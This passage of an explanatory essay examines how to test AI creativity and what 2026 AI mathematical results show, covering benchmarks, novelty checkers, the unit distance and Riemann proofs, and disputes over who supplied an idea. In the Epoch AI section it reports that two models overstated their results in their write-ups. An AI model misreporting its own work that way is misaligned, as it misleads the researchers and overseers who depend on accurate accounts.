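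Between them, the systems solved all ten problems in October. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for a total of $36, and that ProofCouncil, which used Astra among other models, solved nine for $1,888. Every answer from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors. Citations had improved but were adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October results into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. In October, a wrong answer could lose points, while a blank one scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Anthropic's system solved three problems and left five blank.

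First Proof measures the first standard well, and the referees' comments give some evidence about combinational and exploratory creativity. The test leaves out choosing the question, making definitions and building theories. The organisers consider these at least as important as proving things, and said in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing them. The test also favours questions with short answers, because someone had to solve each problem and write up the solution in a few pages.

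### Open problems and automatic checks

Problems that nobody has solved protect even better against copying. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were still open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. An answer counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted it. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that Astra solved five with more attempts and larger budgets. Most human mathematicians would solve none of them, so we can't conclude much from the low score about whether a model can solve new problems in general. The test has the same limits as First Proof, because people chose the questions and an accepted proof may still use ideas from the literature.

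Other tests take problems from papers that appeared after the model's training data were collected. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists several, including LemmaBench and ArXivMath. These tests are easier to renew than First Proof, but the answers are online, so a model with web access may find them.

A program that could judge novelty would make all this much faster. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built one for mathematics. It translates a theorem into Lean and then checks it in stages:

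1. It runs Lean's automatic methods. If one of them proves the theorem within seconds, the theorem is trivial.
2. It searches Lean's main library for the same theorem.
3. It searches two collections with a total of about 17 million statements from papers and books, and a language model judges whether any earlier statement is equivalent.

The design also compares proofs by the earlier results they use. The distance between two proofs is 1 minus the number of results they share divided by the total number of distinct results they use. Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, so their distance was 1 − 5/18, or about 0.72. Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes are very different, but their distance was only 0.5 because both Lean versions called the same library theorem. The measure therefore compares the Lean versions of proofs, which may not preserve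 the ideas.

Porto tried the earlier stages on ten papers, including five that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. Seven theorems got through the translation into Lean, but only four of those translations were faithful. An earlier attempt had defined a special kind of number as "True", and Lean accepted it. Many of the older results that the withdrawn papers duplicated were also missing from the searchable collections. So if such a program labels a result "new", that means only that it found no match.

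Outside mathematics, a language model can grade novelty directly. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) sets out a rubric with up to three points each for originality, addressing a gap in earlier work, and not being obvious. The grader compares an idea with a supplied description of the background, so an idea from a paper that the description omits could still get full marks. These checks assess whether a result is new to the literature, but they can't show whether it was new to the model or how the model reached it.

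### Learning unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on simple notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each has a different rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles is little help.

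In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included most of the public training puzzles in the model's training data. A second, harder version appeared in March 2025. Leading models at first scored below 10%, but in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. The third version consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes.

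The first two versions score correct answers, so they measure Chollet's standard only indirectly. A high score reflects efficient learning if the solver has had little relevant practice, but a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Counting actions in the games measures efficiency more directly, but it still leaves out practice during training. The tests also leave out most of what Deutsch and Boden care about. A solver must form a hypothesis and check it against the examples, which is a small instance of abduction, but the designers guarantee that a simple rule exists.

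### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for the most demanding standards. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model that succeeded could not have read the answer, and the theory is both an excellent explanation in Deutsch's sense and a transformation of physics in Boden's sense.

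The corpus's cutoff date matters a great deal, however. By Zahavy's account, Einstein had the crucial idea, that acceleration mimics gravity, in 1907 while finishing a review of relativity, and the review discusses it. A corpus that ended in 1911 would therefore contain the result of the jump that Zahavy thinks models cannot make, so testing the jump itself would require an earlier cutoff, such as 1906. With the 1911 corpus, a model would still have to combine Einstein's idea with the mathematics of curved spaces and find the right equations, which took Einstein years and included a two-year detour. But this is closer to the work that Zahavy already considers within a model's reach.

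Such a test also has practical problems. Old books often have later prefaces and notes, so a single misdated edition could reveal the answer. The people who write the prompts know the theory and might unintentionally hint at it, so the prompts should be fixed in advance and published, as Mossel recommends. Failure would be hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern model. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens of text from before 1914, but they built it to study how people of the time wrote and thought. A model of that size would probably have trouble with the calculations in general relativity even if it produced the right idea.

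## What recent AI discoveries show about problem-solving

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems. The best documented is Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, because nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and traced where its ideas came from.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arranging four points as the corners of a unit square gives four such pairs, while arranging them as the corners of two equilateral triangles with unit sides and one side in common gives five.

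For large n, a square grid does much better. The grid consists of all the points with whole-number coordinates in a large square, and some lengths occur in many directions. The length 5 occurs in twelve, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, −3), so nearly every point has twelve other points at distance 5. This makes about 6n pairs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns the distance into 1. The length √65 occurs in 16 directions and √1105 in 32. The number 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of directions.

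But longer lengths need bigger grids. Erdős showed that the number of partners per point in these grids grows without limit as n increases, though more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. He conjectured, and most specialists believed, that no arrangement does much better: for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture false. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, n^ε does not reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so the result concerns extremely large n and doesn't help with arranging a million points.

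### Letting the number system grow

We can also treat each grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers, and among them 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is one unit from zero and corresponds to the direction (3, 4). For each prime that splits this way, we can choose either of the two factors, so each extra prime doubles the number of directions.

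A number field is a system of numbers made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one member. The numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2, and adding √5 raises the degree to 4.

The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to choose one larger field and let the grid grow. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, calculated that this gives the same growth as the original grid for any field, so someone who tried it would see no sign that the choice of field matters. The OpenAI model instead kept the primes and the size limit on the numbers fixed, and let the field's degree grow. In suitable fields, a prime such as 101 splits into more and more factors as the degree rises, and the choices between factors multiply.

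An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 2. After f steps there are n = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f partners. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 partners, which is a fixed power of n.

As the degree rises, the gain could be lost if the usable numbers become too thinly spread or if the factors don't combine into actual members of the field. The proof controls the first problem with an infinite class field tower, an endless sequence of growing fields that Golod and Shafarevich showed to exist in the 1960s. To address the second, it sorts products of factors into classes so that comparing two products in the same class yields an actual member of the field. If 1,000 products fall into 10 classes, some class contains at least 100 of them.

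Most of these ingredients were already in print. Alon and colleagues trace the sorting argument to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and they credit Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna for towers in which infinitely many primes split. Other mathematicians had used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow in this problem. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

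### How much help an expert would have needed

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős's problems, explains why people missed the construction. A good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions:

1. Spend significant time on the problem.
2. Seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it.
3. Think it worth a long effort to extend the grid construction to other number fields.
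4. Know enough class field theory to see that existing results about infinite towers could finish the proof.

If one specialist in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The model met them all, and Bloom credits its patience and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found the counterexample if it had looked for one, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Arul Shankar gives the model more credit. After reading its written reasoning, he concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas. The model spent most of that reasoning trying to build a counterexample, running through many ideas quickly and then working methodically once it reached the crucial one.

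Timothy Gowers proposes making such judgements more exact with a measure he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gowers's version is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct a proof. An expert could do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40. Gowers therefore suggests a measure like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the hint.

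Gowers imagines a book of general hints in which the most useful hints have the shortest codes. For this proof, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. Choosing between "proof" and "counterexample" takes one bit, but he thinks the hint should count for more because it was so surprising. It would be worth log₂ 16, or 4 bits, to an expert who gave a counterexample a 1 in 16 chance. A second hint would lead from the grid to the Gaussian integers and then to larger fields. The third, which Sawin suggested, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin thought an expert would probably still need some help after that.

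Gowers guesses that the total is fairly short. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which used several surprising ideas, would have needed far more hints. He calls this speculation, and nobody has yet calculated the measure for either proof.

The comparison explains his reaction to the news. At first he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, which seemed to require a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing this by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say this had happened. He would still have recommended the paper to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

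Gowers's measure also gives a rough idea of what computing power can achieve. If 10,000 agents each follow a different set of hints, they can cover about 13 bits, since 2¹³ is 8,192. Doubling the number of agents adds only one bit. Brute force can therefore replace short hints, but to find a proof that needs 40 bits of hints, a system would have to be good at choosing which ones to try.

### The Riemann hypothesis

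The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error for primes up to x grows hardly faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Formally, it says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single vertical line.

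On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean code (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code correctly states and proves the Riemann Hypothesis. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

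By early December people had made progress towards a readable proof, but no complete one seemed to exist. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The hard part is an upper bound on certain sums over primes. Known methods then show that a zero to the right of the line would violate this bound, and a symmetry rules out zeros to the left. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working draft with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. On 1 December the mathematician Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of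 the Riemann hypothesis*.

The proof meets the standard of reaching a correct answer without having seen it. It is harder to tell whether it meets David Deutsch's standard, which requires an explanation that is hard to vary. The original proof was easy to vary in at least one sense, since more than 99.5% of its lines were unnecessary. But a proof may contain an explanation even if people fail to understand it. The short version, or a later one, may reveal why the hypothesis is true, and Claude's help in shortening the proof suggests that AI can contribute to finding explanations too.

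Mathematicians also distinguish between proving and explaining in their own work. Sergiu Klainerman and his collaborators have a proof about the stability of black holes that is well over two thousand pages long. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says he can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual proof. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as for a new proof. It seems reasonable to say that the Riemann hypothesis is solved but still lacks a good explanation.

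Some of the difficulty of reading AI proofs may come from how models construct them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models reprove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The models tended to argue from definitions and basic assumptions where Euclid cites an established theorem. These made up about 40% of the references in Claude Opus 4.6's proofs, compared with 13% in a standard English edition. But about 68% of Opus's proofs still followed Euclid's reasoning, with finer or coarser steps, while 27% took a different route. Different routes were more common for complex propositions. Euclid's proofs are surely in the models' training data, so the models did not simply reproduce them.

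### Statements about every possible method

Two results from late November are harder to attribute to a lucky search than the unit distance result, because they prove that no method of a certain kind can exist. A sceptic could still put the unit distance result down to luck, since one family of examples is enough to refute a conjecture.

The first concerns two ways of getting a number from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Researchers had been trying to prove this since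 the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the theorem on 23 November, both with Lean versions.

The second discovery concerns multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ multiplications. In October, OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 operations. For n = 10,000, that is a billion instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The October result was a construction, which a search could in principle find. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method has a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

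Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and most had expected Erdős's conjecture to be true. A model that only reproduced the prevailing opinion in its training data would have been wrong about both.

### Whether any of the proofs introduced a new concept

Even a very general theorem may need no new concepts. Klainerman contrasts Niels Henrik Abel's work on equations of degree five or higher with Galois's. Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves these equations, but mathematicians have largely forgotten his original proof. Galois revealed the structure behind the answer, and his ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman argues that AI's achievements so far do not show that it can invent new concepts.

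So far, the unit distance proof looks closer to Abel's work than to Galois's. Bloom thinks the proof shows that number theory has much more to offer geometry than people suspected, but that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. According to Gangloff, one sign of a fruitful concept is that people reuse it. Sawin considered extending the proof's idea to two related problems, how few different distances n points can have and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both.

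The Riemann proof is a better candidate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people were "pretty sure" the problem needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If so, the proof must contain one or the other. Early signs point to a new connection, because Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on very initial analysis the proof appears to use the full power of modern theories that number theorists had already built.

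One step looks unusual. The proof applies an existing construction, the theta lift, many times in a row, and the length of the chain grows like √x. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length. The unit distance proof similarly let something grow that would naturally be kept fixed. If this is a general technique that models use well, it might count as a method that others can learn, but two cases are too few to tell.

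Alpöge also had a large part in the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. If the Riemann proof contains a new concept, it may be hard to tell whether Alpöge or Claude came up with it. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the matrix bound are only weeks old, and nobody seems to have identified a new concept in them yet.

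### Who supplied the idea

Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but it can't show where the proof's ideas came from. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations shows how hard it can be to establish their origin. These equations describe fluid flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had found a proof that this can happen under a smooth outside force.

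The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who was using Anthropic's AI. OpenAI denies seeing the work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science report from September 2026, gives both accounts. Klainerman notes that Buckmaster credits the ideas behind his own programme to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

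So the idea could have reached the model through published papers, user data, or a person who had heard what was working and chose the prompt accordingly. Outsiders can't confirm any of these routes or rule out all three, because they have neither the records Mossel asks for nor a reliable account of what each person knew.

Gowers's measure shows why a rumour could matter. Suppose a thousand approaches look equally promising and someone mentions which one is succeeding. That remark contains only about 10 bits, but it cuts the search a thousandfold. Even learning that a problem is within reach could persuade a company to spend millions of dollars on it. A system given such a hint might still do nearly all the technical work. Its success would then be strong evidence that it can carry out a plan, but weaker evidence that it can find one.

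In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can occur without any outside force. Tao says the proof follows one of the expected paths, finding an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby. The general plan was therefore known in advance, and the achievement was making it work.

The unit distance proof has a milder version of the problem. OpenAI's model produced it in one attempt, and nobody has reported a person supplying the key step. But the write-up failed to cite several closely related papers. Wood observes that if a human author had done this, readers would assume the author did not know the papers and had found the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that has, in some sense, read everything.

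### A training method the models did not find

The research group Epoch AI tested a different kind of discovery in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from greater ability.

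This was one task, and the two models that had not been exposed to the method were not the strongest of 2026. Still, the contrast with the mathematical results is large and has several plausible explanations.

One difference is how much work it takes to find out whether an idea works. A proof checker can determine whether each step is valid, while a training experiment produces a noisy score after a long run. Suppose a new method improves a score by one point, while identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. Testing the method properly would take 16 runs, eight with it and eight without, and even then the expected difference would be only twice its standard error. Testing many ideas once each takes fewer runs per idea, but the apparent winner may just be the luckiest, which would make it easy to overstate a result.

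Feedback also matters during training. Developers can reward millions of attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as calculations and code. They cannot do the same with research projects that each take weeks and have no agreed score. Klainerman asks what reward could have led a system to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. Developers could try to reward concepts that shorten many later proofs, but that choice would already involve a theory of what makes a concept good.

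AI has also solved problems without a program to check the answer. The unit distance proof was written in ordinary mathematical language, and people verified it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical discovery in the wild*, used the publicly available model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to prove five new results in the theory of infinite-dimensional spaces. No automatic score could guide the search, and the two researchers checked and edited the proofs themselves. Each problem still had a precise statement, and an expert could recognise a complete proof. An open-ended research problem often lacks both, so the solver also has to decide what would count as success.

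Another advantage of mathematics is that a model can work out the consequences of its assumptions without collecting more facts. Williams says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan depends on what particular guests and suppliers will do, and reasoning can't replace asking them.

### Which versions of "they only interpolate" survive

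Models do more than repeat solutions from their corpus. Otherwise, every specialist would have to have overlooked a published disproof of Erdős's conjecture, as well as published proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the matrix bound. The last three results are general statements, so models can prove those as well as find examples.

The results also refute the broader interpolation argument if "new" means that nobody knew the answer and "near" refers to closeness in wording, subject or prevailing opinion. Defenders of the argument can reply that the unit distance proof was near the model's training data in mathematical method, since it extended a familiar grid using familiar theorems. They may well be right, but they would then have to accept that a model can solve a famous open problem.

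Models still usually fail on hard open problems. Wood points out that a list of successes leaves out the failures, and GPT-6 Astra failed on nearly all of the open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. But a checker can discard the failed attempts, so that the system gives either a correct proof or none. The model's attempts can therefore be unreliable, as critics say, while the answers people receive are dependable.

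The claim that models only recombine known ideas has not been refuted, and the unit distance proof supports it. But the claim distinguishes models from most mathematicians only if it means that models cannot produce a new concept that others go on to use. None of the 2026 proofs has yet shown that they can, though the Riemann proof could once mathematicians have understood it fully.

The narrowest surviving version of the argument is about problems where nobody has specified the goal and there is no quick way to recognise success. Epoch AI's result supports this version only weakly. The test would provide much stronger evidence if researchers repeated it with the models that produced the mathematical proofs, using several human inventions that those models had not seen.
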